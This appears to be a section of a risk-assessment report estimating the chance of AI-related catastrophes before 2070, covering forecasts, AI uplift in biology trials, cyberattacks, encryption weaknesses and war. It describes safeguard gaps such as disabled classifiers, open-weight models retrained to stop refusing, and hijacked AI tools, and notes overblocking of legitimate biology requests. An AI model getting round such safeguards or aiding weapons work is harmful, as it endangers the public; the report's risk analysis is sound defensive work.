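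A single test will provide only weak evidence about which source to trust. Metaculus users gave a 40 percent chance of an AI malfunction that kills 1,000 people or costs $200 billion by the end of 2031, while the LEAP medians imply at most about 16 percent. Someone who trusts both sources equally now should favour LEAP by only 58 to 42 if no such malfunction happens, and Metaculus by 71 to 29 if one does.

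The remaining disagreement also matters less for policy at this level. Group estimates of the chance of a million deaths by the end of 2069 range from about 14 percent (the LEAP medians) to about 45 percent (the rogue-AI market). At $10 million per life and a constant annual risk, the expected loss is between $35 billion and $140 billion a year. A safety measure that cost $1 billion a year and cut the risk by a tenth would be worthwhile at either end of that range. At 4 percent, the lowest of Samotsvety's individual forecasts, it would roughly break even. The size of the risk reduction may be harder to estimate than the risk itself, since evidence about how well safety measures work is also thin.

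### Asking underwriters to price imagined disasters

Forecasters may also miss disasters that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how often each would happen and what it would cost. An agency would combine the estimates with evidence from real events, publish the results and commission another scenario. A US terrorism insurance programme already asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks.

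The estimates go into a standard insurance model called a compound Poisson process. Disasters arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes a loss Z, which varies from one disaster to the next. If N disasters happen in t years, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N.

The average loss per year is λ multiplied by the average size of Z. That average can hide the difference that matters for the 2070 question. A failure that costs $50 billion once in 50 years and one that costs $2 trillion once in 2,000 years both average $1 billion a year, but only the second can reach the trillion-dollar threshold in a single event. If q is the share of disasters that cost at least $1 trillion, the chance of at least one in t years is

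1 − e^(−λqt).

For the rarer failure, λ is 0.0005 and q is 1, which gives about a 2 percent chance over 43 years.

Carpenter and colleagues argue that analysts who consider only past events will underestimate the total risk. If the imagined scenarios add up to an average loss of $10 billion a year and an analyst thought of only 30 percent of that risk, the estimate would be $7 billion a year too low. The method could also correct exaggerated fears, because underwriters who did not write a frightening story can judge it sceptically and give it a very low probability.

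The basic model treats disasters as independent, although one newly discovered weakness could lead to several attacks in a row. Published scenarios might also give ideas to attackers or misaligned AI systems, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of them private. The underwriters would still have to guess the frequency of events that have never happened, a kind of guess Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. They would have firmer evidence for what such events would cost, because insurers have paid claims for power cuts, closed ports and failed computer systems.

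## Could AI help people cause a deadly pandemic?

AI could plausibly help people cause a pandemic that kills a million people before 2070. An attacker might use it to make a dangerous pathogen, or researchers working faster with its help might accidentally release one. Experiments have tested only some of the steps to such a pandemic. Models now outscore most experts on written virology tests, but in the largest laboratory trial so far they did not help beginners complete the lab work.

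### Six stages of an attack

A deliberate attack must succeed at six stages, and a failure at any of them stops it or keeps the death toll low. An accident can happen without intent or a plan for release.

| Stage | Evidence that AI helps |
|---|---|
| Intent | Almost none that AI creates it |
| Knowledge | Strong, mostly from written tests |
| Materials and laboratory skill | Weak for beginners, and trials have not tested how people would obtain materials |
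| Release | Weak, and mostly from older models |
| Spread from person to person | Weak, since this depends mainly on the pathogen |
| Public health response | Mixed, since AI may help defenders too |

The probabilities of the stages multiply. Suppose AI raises an attacker's chance of knowing enough from 10 to 90 percent, but the chance of succeeding in the laboratory stays at 5 percent. The chance of getting through both stages rises ninefold, from 0.5 to 4.5 percent, but any one attacker would still probably fail.

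There is some evidence that people with worrying aims already use AI. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). This is the company's own account, and the scientists may not have wanted to develop a weapon.

The evidence on knowledge is much better. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known comparison for planning a release, an earlier RAND study in which 45 participants planned imaginary attacks. Groups with a language model and the internet did not produce significantly better plans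 than groups with the internet alone, but AI has improved a great deal since that study.

### Trials with beginners

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people with little training on biology problems done at a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Beginners with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models working alone scored higher than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not using the models' full abilities.

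Laboratory work also takes practical skill, which is harder to get from a written answer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, three of which represented the core skills for building a virus. They worked with a harmless virus, and the organisers supplied the equipment and materials but few instructions.

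Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). These successes are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. A standard calculation from these counts gives a range from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better.

The results on individual tasks look slightly more favourable to AI. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the AI group succeeded more often than the internet group on four of the five tasks. For example, 69 percent of the AI group grew human cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. Active Site estimates that AI multiplied the average beginner's success by between 0.69 and 2.4.

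The trial may understate how much AI can help a determined attacker. METR points out that some participants were slow to learn how to use the models, and that 40 percent never uploaded a picture of their work. Four new frontier models also came out during the trial. It may also overstate this help, because a real attacker would not be given a fully equipped laboratory, and the trial's virus is easier to build than some dangerous ones.

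The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks. Some participants who had seemed to lack practical skill had gone wrong earlier, at a step they could do entirely on a computer, and the models had often misled them. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect.

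### Experts and the developers' own conclusions

Trained biologists need less help than beginners, so AI might make them dangerous sooner. In a test with 33 participants that Anthropic published earlier in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though none of their plans was fully workable. The test involved no laboratory work. Testing experts in a laboratory is harder, partly because it is less clear what counts as success in new research.

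Anthropic ran another exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of 16 participants who worked on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders thought that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to mistake small variations on existing work for new ideas.

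Anthropic uses two thresholds for these risks. Its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon and, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Mythos 5.2 did not cross this second, higher threshold either.

OpenAI first treated a product as having High biological and chemical capability in July 2025 (OpenAI, *ChatGPT agent System Card*). Its GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, have the same rating, one level below Critical (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested one of them before release and found no distinct step up in biological capability (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

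These ratings don't contradict the trial with beginners. The ratings apply to newer models, and a developer that waited for a laboratory trial to prove the danger might add safeguards too late.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

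Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Taken literally, the experts' forecast for 2028 should therefore have risen to 1.5 percent.

A later survey suggests that forecasters did not make that change. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3's result was known. This survey counted both attacks and accidents, and asked for the chance that one would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median answer was again 0.3 percent, although the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent. The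 different panels may explain this, but forecasters may also have found a high test score less alarming once a model had achieved it and no attack had followed.

The same forecasters had expected 27 percent of beginners with AI to complete the core tasks in the laboratory trial, about five times the actual figure. After 65 of them learned the result, their median risk estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Only 26 lowered their estimates, and nine raised them.

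The table extends the forecasts to the end of 2069, assuming the yearly risk stays constant for 43 years. The last column also assumes that one in three epidemics that meet the surveys' threshold would kill at least a million people.

| Scenario | Chance per year, survey's threshold | By end of 2069 | A million deaths by end of 2069 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 survey, baseline | 0.3% | 12% | 4% |
| AI matches expert virologists | 1.5% | 48% | 19% |
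| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% | 42% | 16% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 16% | 6% |
| Later survey, after the laboratory trial | 0.2% | 8% | 3% |
| A future trial finds 25% success with AI, 5% without | 0.7% | 26% | 10% |
| A future trial finds 50% success | 1.3% | 43% | 17% |

The one-in-three ratio is a guess, but forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament give it some support. Williams reports that superforecasters expected two biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050 and about 0.19 with at least 100,000, so the expected number falls by a factor of about 3.3 for each tenfold rise in deaths. The ratio could be different for a pathogen that spreads easily. In Madhav and colleagues' simulations of natural outbreaks, two thirds of the pandemics that killed a million people went on to kill ten million. The 19 percent would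 become 35 percent if two thirds of human-caused epidemics at the lower threshold also reached a million deaths, and 12 percent if only a fifth did.

Some of this risk would exist without AI, so the difference between 19 and 4 percent, about 15 percentage points, is a better estimate of what AI adds if it matches expert virologists. This estimate is still approximate because the 4 percent baseline already includes whatever help participants expected from AI by 2028.

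The later survey deserves more weight because its participants had seen both o3's score and the trial. But the risk seems unlikely to stay at 0.2 percent a year until 2070. The forecasters expected beginners' success with AI to reach 7 percent in a 2026 trial and 11 percent in 2030. It seems more likely than not that AI will give beginners substantial practical help within four decades. The surveys would then imply a risk of 10 percent or more at the million-death threshold, unless defences also improve.

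### Three reasons for doubt

Sceptics argue that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing experiments. The laboratory trial is good evidence for this, since the models that helped people with written questions made little difference in the laboratory. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, which people can learn. Inexperience may stop most people today, but it is a poor safeguard for governments to rely on.

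Machines could also take over some of the practical work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments with DNA. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare the supplies and deal with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations did not involve living cells or animals. The laboratory is an early sign that the skill barrier could fall, but it is not evidence that beginners can already get around it.

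Capable attackers are also rare, because few people have both the skill to make a dangerous pathogen and the desire to kill. But AI could increase their number by giving more people the skill. Suppose 100,000 people have the skill, and each has a one in ten million chance of attempting an attack in a given year. There would be an average of one attempt per century. If AI gave the skill to ten million people, each with the same chance of attempting an attack, the average would be one attempt per year.

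*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes a more careful version of this argument. In its model, AI helps another 10 percent of people with science degrees make a complex virus and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15 percent to 1 percent, which adds an expected 12,000 deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added risk gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, although a few enormous epidemics could account for most of that. The laboratory trial found no sign of a 10-percentage-point gain in mid-2025, even on easier tasks with supplies provided.

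The poor record of biological weapons is a third reason for doubt. Nobody suspects that any past biological attack killed 100,000 people. Forecasters in the tournament pointed out that such weapons are expensive to develop and hard to aim, so governments usually have better ways to kill their enemies. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want a biological one as a deterrent, and that a few attackers might want to kill indiscriminately.

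The record is also too short to rule out the forecasts. If the true risk were 0.3 percent a year, there would be a 79 percent chance of no such event in 80 years. Even at 1.5 percent a year, the chance would be 30 percent. An accident could also happen even if no one saw a use for the weapon. The tournament's superforecasters expected 0.68 laboratory escapes with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050, and its experts expected 0.5. Neither figure measures how AI would change the rate of accidents. The rate could rise if AI leads to more experiments, or fall if AI catches mistakes.

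The skill barrier is the strongest of these objections for now, but it is also the one that better AI is most likely to weaken. Few people want to cause a pandemic, which may do more than anything else to keep the risk low, and AI has less effect on how many do.

### Safeguards and their gaps

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and run separate programs called classifiers that check conversations and block harmful ones. Anthropic also limits who can use its less restricted models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research must apply to use Mythos 5.2.

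The experts in the 2025 survey thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In the scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus, they estimated that safeguards would cut the yearly risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, removing about nine tenths of the increase over the baseline.

This estimate assumes demanding measures. Companies would have to keep their most capable models private and make them hard to trick into giving forbidden answers, and the law would have to require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Some developers instead publish their models for anyone to download. Users can retrain such a model to stop it refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

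Safeguards on private models can fail too. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological classifiers did not check conversations on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking of dangerous conversations and the logging that would have alerted the company to them.

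Anthropic later used another Claude model to search the conversations and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Its own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which people tried to make the model misbehave, leaving 62 from other sources. So there was little sign of large-scale misuse, but the company thought that a would-be attacker could probably have got a job with one of its contractors.

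SecureBio found a smaller gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards. With the classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused one type of dangerous request. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time. The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, which shows the value of having more than one layer of protection.

Stricter filters also block legitimate research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced false alarms by having Claude Fable 5 block about 85 percent fewer biology requests, while still barring areas such as virology. If most of the previously blocked requests were harmless, this change may have added little risk.

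### Would the disaster count?

A pandemic that killed a million people would probably also meet the trillion-dollar threshold, as COVID-19 did many times over. An epidemic that killed a few hundred thousand might cost a trillion dollars too if governments closed borders and workplaces to contain it. The financial threshold is therefore probably easier for a pandemic to reach than the death threshold, and the probability of reaching it should lie between the values in the last two columns of the table.

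Proving that AI was responsible could be much harder. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Even if investigators traced a future virus to the person who made it, they might not learn whether that person had used AI, or whether the attack would have failed without it. An AI company's records could help, but the company would have none if the attacker ran the model on their own computer.

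The answer would also depend on the rule for attributing a pandemic to AI. If a biologist used AI to save a few weeks of reading, the case might meet a test of material contribution but fail a "but for" test. When it was uncertain whether an outbreak had escaped from a laboratory, the tournament asked an expert panel for a probability, and an outbreak with a 30 percent chance of having done so counted as 0.3 of an event. The 2070 question has to resolve Yes or No, and it could resolve No after a pandemic that AI had made possible.

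## Could AI cyberattacks or failures cost a trillion dollars?

A cyberattack or software failure involving AI could plausibly cost a trillion dollars before 2070, mostly in lost output. The most expensive cyber event so far caused about a hundredth of that damage. Such an event would be much less likely to kill a million people, because computer failures usually kill indirectly, and slowly enough for others to respond.

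### Past losses

In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that destroyed data on the computers it infected. They targeted Ukraine, but the program spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

The largest accidental failure came in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Parametrix, a cyber insurance firm, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

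In late October 2026, thieves took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group that it also holds responsible for stealing $1.4 billion from another exchange, Bybit (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

| Event | Estimated loss | Share of $1 trillion | Increase needed to reach $1 trillion |
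|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | 1% | 100 times |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion (largest US companies only) | 0.54% | 185 times |
| Bybit theft, 2025 | $1.4 billion | 0.14% | 714 times |
| Binance theft, 2026 | $6.3 billion | 0.63% | 159 times |

The Binance figure probably overstates the lasting damage. Within days, companies and investigators froze about $3 billion of the stolen money, and Binance used its reserves to replace what customers lost. A theft also transfers wealth rather than stopping production, as an outage does.

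AI played a part in the theft, perhaps a small one. By Binance's account, the intruders spent months preparing and used a tampered download, a fake recruitment process and the company's own AI tools to reach its engineers' devices (EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026)). The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Under a "but for" test, the theft would count as an AI disaster only if the thieves could not have succeeded without that tool.

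These events give a very rough idea of how often larger losses might occur. Suppose the three that cost more than $5 billion were the only ones of that size in the ten years from 2017 to 2026, a rate of 0.3 a year. A trillion dollars is 200 times $5 billion. The chance of a trillion-dollar event by the end of 2069 is then 54 percent if each tenfold increase in loss makes an event 3.4 times rarer, as with deaths in wars between states, and 6 percent if it makes an event ten times rarer. Three events are far too few to show which assumption is more accurate, and neither figure is specific to AI.

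### From a local failure to a systemic one

The output lost in a failure depends on how much of the economy stops and for how long. The world produces about $130 trillion a year, or $356 billion a day, so the loss is roughly

share of world output stopped × days stopped × $356 billion.

A failure that stopped a tenth of world output would have to last 28 days to cost a trillion dollars, and one that stopped 2 percent would have to last 140 days. Companies can make up some lost production later, so either stoppage would probably have to last longer.

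Shared software increases the share of the economy that a single failure can stop. Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update crashed less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. A similar fault in Windows itself could have reached a hundred times as many. Multiplying the $5.4 billion loss to the largest American companies by a hundred gives $540 billion for those companies alone. This calculation is too crude to be a forecast, because CrowdStrike's customers include many of the companies that lose most when their computers stop.

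Dependence on one supplier has the same effect even when customers use different software. Trout and colleagues reported that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments of AI. A supplier's customers could all lose access without any technical fault. In June 2026 the US government ordered a suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If hospitals, banks and factories depended on such models for daily work, an order like that could do as much damage as an attack.

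How long a failure lasts depends on what broke. CrowdStrike's customers still had their data, and most could restart their machines within days. NotPetya's victims had to rebuild systems from backups. A faulty AI model might take longer to fix if it had made wrong decisions for months before anyone noticed, because people would have to find and correct those decisions as well as replace the model. Companies would also take longer to recover if they no longer employed people who could do the work without AI.

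Losing electricity or payment systems is worse because it stops companies whose own computers still work. For example, a shop can't keep food cold without electricity or sell it without a way to take payments.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) relates such failures to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system whose parts depend closely on each other, small faults can combine unexpectedly, even if each part seems to work as intended. Chin's example is a global supply chain with little slack, where a minor disruption spreads faster than people can contain it. Testing each AI system separately would not be enough to find such failures.

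### The Lloyd's payments scenario

Lloyd's (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies produced the best-known estimate of a trillion-dollar cyber event by modelling an attack on a major payments system that disrupts business worldwide. In the model, the average loss is $3.5 trillion of world output over five years, about a quarter of the $13.6 trillion that Lloyd's (2024) estimated for a pandemic. The United States loses $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion.

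| Severity | Loss over five years | Stated probability | Stated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | 1 in 30 years |
| Severe | about $9 trillion (implied by the average) | 0.50% | 1 in 200 years |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | 1 in 1,000 years |

Even the mildest version costs more than twice the trillion-dollar threshold. The probabilities are harder to interpret because Lloyd's describes them as chances over the next five years, but a once-in-30-years event has a 3.3 percent chance of happening in any given year.

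The three probabilities add up to 3.94 percent. At constant risk, this implies a 29 percent chance by the end of 2069 if the total covers five years, or 82 percent if it covers a single year. The five-year reading is safer to use because it follows the wording and gives the lower figure.

Either figure is partly a guess. Lloyd's accepts that such attacks would be highly sophisticated and "have never been seen" (The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*), so the modellers had no similar attacks from which to calculate a rate. Their loss estimates may also be too high, since other scenarios in the same series cost far more than the real events they are based on. But they published the scenario in 2023, before AI models could find and exploit software flaws without human help.

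The scenario doesn't specify that attackers use AI. If nearly all of them do by the 2060s, almost the whole 29 percent could count towards the 2070 question under a loose reading of "AI related". Perhaps far less would count if the question included only attacks that wouldn't have happened without AI.

### Cybercrime forecasts and single disasters

Ordinary cybercrime already costs more in a year than any single cyber event has. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The table shows experts' median forecasts of these losses from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 LEAP survey.

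| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts gave a one in four chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion in 2031 if AI progressed rapidly. Many expected AI to make fraud more convincing through faked voices, faked videos and messages written for each victim. Those with high forecasts thought AI would help attackers more than defenders, because old computer systems and people's habits are slow to change.

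The forecasts imply total losses from 2026 to 2031 of about $220 billion with slow progress and $310 billion with rapid progress, if losses grow smoothly between the years in the table. If annual losses then stayed at the 2031 level, the total since the start of 2026 would pass a trillion dollars around 2048 in the slow case and 2041 in the rapid one. Even in the rapid case, losses over that period would average about $63 billion a year, or 0.05 percent of today's world output.

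Such a total would combine a very large number of separate crimes, most of which would have happened without the others, so it would not be a trillion-dollar disaster in the usual sense. Banks and shops can plan for steady losses and include them in their prices, as they do with theft. A single attack that cost a trillion dollars would hit its victims all at once, so they would all need help from each other and from their insurers at the same time. Fraud also mostly transfers money to criminals, so it costs society less than the amount stolen.

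Total losses in a single year could also pass a trillion dollars. That would happen in the mid-2040s if losses kept growing at about 22 percent a year, the rate implied by the rapid forecast. Growth that fast is unlikely to last that long, because victims and governments would spend more on prevention as losses rose. Even if losses did pass a trillion dollars in a year, the total would probably not count as one disaster under the 2070 question.

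### Weaknesses in encryption

In 2026, AI may have created another route to a very large loss. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed on 5 December that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

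Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. It protects bank logins, private calls and Wi-Fi networks, and can help secure cars and a city's electrical grid (Paoletto 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). If the encryption were broken, attackers could read information they had already copied, even if its owners had since moved to new encryption. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later.

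A failure of digital signatures could cause more sudden damage. Computers use these signatures to check that a software update comes from its maker and that a payment instruction comes from the account holder. Attackers who could forge them might disrupt many banks and companies at once, and the victims could no longer trust the updates they needed to repair the damage.

Cryptocurrencies also depend on digital signatures. They were worth more than a trillion dollars in total throughout 2025, so a loss of confidence in them could reach the trillion-dollar threshold if falls in asset prices counted as damage. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply in the week of the disclosures.

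The public evidence doesn't show how serious the weaknesses are. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most widely used kinds of encryption, was affected (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). But the NSA's guidance does not describe either as broken, and suggests longer RSA keys as a possible temporary measure (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to change their algorithms quickly.

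The danger depends on whether organisations replace the old methods before attackers find the same weaknesses. An executive order from June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish replacing them, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish in the first half of 2027. If attackers had a 10 percent chance each year of finding the weaknesses, starting in 2027, they would have a 34 percent chance of finding them by the end of 2030 and a 61 percent chance by the end of 2035. Replacing the old methods sooner would therefore remove much of the risk, if the new ones are sound.

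The weaknesses disclosed in December do not affect the replacement standards, which were designed to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. But many of these standards use mathematical structures called lattices, and a few days before the December disclosure, Anthropic published a theoretical attack that it said lowered long-term confidence in some lattices. That attack has no practical consequences for today's systems. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* had described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature method, and on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

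The cryptographer Matthew Green thinks AI has become good at this work at about as good a time as possible (quoted in Willison 2026). Organisations are already replacing old encryption, and flaws found in the new methods now can be fixed before everyone depends on them. Green makes an exception for the case where AI defeats all the hard mathematical problems that public-key cryptography relies on. That would be far more serious than one broken standard, because there might be no replacement ready.

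### Attackers and defenders

AI that can find security flaws can help both attackers and defenders. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for a wave of AI-enabled attacks, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Many signatories sell AI or security products, which gives them a commercial reason to encourage spending on defence. But they also run systems that attackers would target, so their warning deserves some weight.

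Developers have tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic began offering selected organisations early access to its Mythos Preview model, and later extended the programme to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One (2026). OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and at first limited the most powerful capabilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). Such limits help only until attackers steal a comparable model or a developer publishes one.

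Attackers' main advantage is that repairing a flaw takes longer than finding it. Suppose 10,000 organisations use the same faulty program, and 90 percent install a repair within a month. The other 1,000 are still exposed. A team of human hackers might have time to attack ten of them, while AI agents could attack them all. The exposed organisations would probably include some that can't easily stop their equipment to update it, such as hospitals and water companies.

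The balance could shift toward defenders over several decades. They can use AI to find and remove flaws in their own programs before release, which leaves fewer for attackers to exploit. They could also use it to rewrite old software that is too expensive for people to replace. The risk may therefore be highest in the next few years, while attackers already have good tools and many organisations still run old systems. If so, assuming that today's level of risk continues to 2070 would overstate the total. But companies will probably also connect more of the economy to AI, which would increase the damage from a successful attack.

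### Could a cyber event kill a million people?

To kill a million Americans in three months, attackers would have to do much more than shut down computers. About 3 million Americans die in a normal year, or 750,000 in three months, so the national death rate would have to rise to 2.3 times its normal level.

The most likely route to a million deaths is a very long power cut. The attack would have to disable the grid over a large area and damage equipment that takes months to replace, and engineers would have to be unable to restore even a partial supply. Water and food deliveries would have to stop, backup generators run out of fuel, and help from other regions arrive too late. If the power cut affected 40 million people, one in 40 would have to die for the toll to reach a million.

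If each of five such failures had a 20 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be 0.03 percent. That could be too low, because one failure makes the next more likely. Fuel pumps and water treatment plants need electricity, for example, and relief workers need communications. Still, people can evacuate, ration fuel and repair equipment by hand, and most criminals want victims who can pay. A state that could do this much damage would also have to expect retaliation.

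Greater dependence on AI could make a faster disaster possible. Suppose 100 million self-driving cars are on the road when the software they share fails. If one car in 100 kills one person, a million people die within minutes. Manufacturers can reduce this risk by sending each update to a few cars first, using different software in different models, and fitting brakes that work without the main computer. A single fault would have to get past all these protections, which makes a million deaths from a cyber event far less likely than a trillion dollars of damage.

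## Could AI cause or worsen a major war?

AI could plausibly help start a war that kills a million people before 2070, or make a smaller war that deadly. If the risk stays constant, Samotsvety's forecast implies a 68 percent chance of at least one war of this size, from any cause, by the end of 2069. There is little evidence on how much AI raises or lowers that chance, so any estimate of AI-caused war deaths depends heavily on which wars people attribute to AI.

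In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin considers war the biggest threat among the ways people could misuse advanced AI, and rates it high in severity and moderate in plausibility. These ratings are initial judgements, not calculations. AI could contribute to war by giving rivals a reason to fight, distorting decisions in a nuclear crisis, automating weapons, or making nuclear forces easier to destroy.

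### Attacking a rival to stop its AI

A government might go to war to stop a rival from gaining lasting military superiority through AI. It would have to believe that the rival was close to succeeding and that neither talks nor sabotage would work. It might then bomb the rival's data centres. The bombing would probably kill few people, so a million deaths would require the rival to retaliate and the fighting to spread.

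Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states have started wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. But they give several reasons why AI might not lead to such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. The two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and China does not yet appear determined to race.

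The danger would be greater if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. AI also makes military strength harder to judge, because governments can't count software's abilities the way they count missiles. Both sides could therefore enter a war expecting to win.

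### Warnings and advice in a nuclear crisis

AI could affect a nuclear decision by detecting an apparent attack or by recommending a response. If leaders have only minutes to decide, they may not have time to check the warning or the recommendation.

Even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a system detects every attack but also raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. About 99 of every 100 alarms are then false, although the system is right on 99.9 percent of days. A leader who knew only the 99.9 percent figure could badly overestimate the chance that an alarm was real.

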